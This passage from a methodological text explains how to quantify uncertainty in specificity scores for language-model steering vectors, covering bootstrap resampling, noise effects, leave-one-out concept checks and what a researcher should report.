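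Comparing a vector with random vectors cannot show whether it is specific to its concept or also promotes a rival concept. Xu and Sun found three interventions that raised the target theory's score, beat random vectors and kept the text coherent, but had almost no specificity when compared with the rival theory's vector. Prompts did separate the two theories, so the judge did not cause the low specificity.

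### Uncertainty from prompts and concepts

A score calculated from 96 prompts would be somewhat different with another 96. To estimate how different, a researcher can use a method called the bootstrap, which draws 96 prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average effects, the shares and the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives an interval.

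A comparison of two vectors should use the same random draws for both and record the difference on each draw. Xu and Sun did this 10,000 times, drawing whole situations to keep versions of the same dilemma together. They decided in advance that a difference below 1/12 of a point was too small to matter. Because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, they treated two vectors as equivalent only if the upper limit for the difference was below that value.

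The interval does not correct the distortion that noise causes when a researcher uses absolute values. In the earlier example, errors of 0.05 on 66 unaffected behaviours reduced a perfectly specific intervention's expected target share from 1 to 0.28. Resampling the prompts adds a second layer of noise of about the same size, which increases the typical error by a factor of √2. The resampled shares therefore average about

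1 / (1 + 66 × 0.05 × √2 × 0.80) ≈ 0.21,

where 0.80 is √(2/π). A typical 95% interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.24, which excludes both the measured share and the true one. It helps to simulate a perfectly specific intervention with the same error and publish its score too. Readers can then see that 0.28 is about the highest share these measurements could be expected to show.

The choice of concepts also adds uncertainty. In the gene benchmark, the sets of five tissues that best matched the full results all included the testis, which has the most specific genes. A researcher can look for influential concepts by leaving out one at a time and recalculating the score. For the dog vector, leaving out "wolf" raises the target share from 0.60 to 0.67, while leaving out "politeness" raises it only to 0.61.

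Another check is to draw random halves of the off-target concepts and count how often one vector still scores higher than another. Each half should be drawn without repeats, because a repeated concept acts like a duplicate entry. The rankings matter more than the values, because halving the list halves the total off-target effect on average, which would raise the dog vector's target share to about 0.75.

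### What to report

A reader needs the following information to interpret a specificity score or repeat the measurement:

- the target's effect in its original units, with an interval, and the minimum effect that the researcher required
- the full concept list, how the researcher chose it, and which entries were merged or weighted
- the prompts, the readout and the strengths of the intervention
- the signed effect profile, and how the researcher turned it into shares, including any threshold for noise
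- the exact formula, with the order q and the similarity matrix if the score uses them
- the largest side effects by name, and any behaviour that had to stay unchanged
- the same score for random vectors, a rival concept's vector and real text about the target
- how much the score and the ranking change with other prompts and other concepts

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends two more comparisons. The first compares steering only the prompts that need it with steering every prompt, including tasks the model already does well. If the researcher switches the vector off for those tasks, the results won't show its side effects on them. The second compares the vector with a much simpler intervention that directly raises the scores of the desired output tokens. If the simpler intervention works equally well, the vector may only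 be making certain words more likely, without changing how the model handles the concept.
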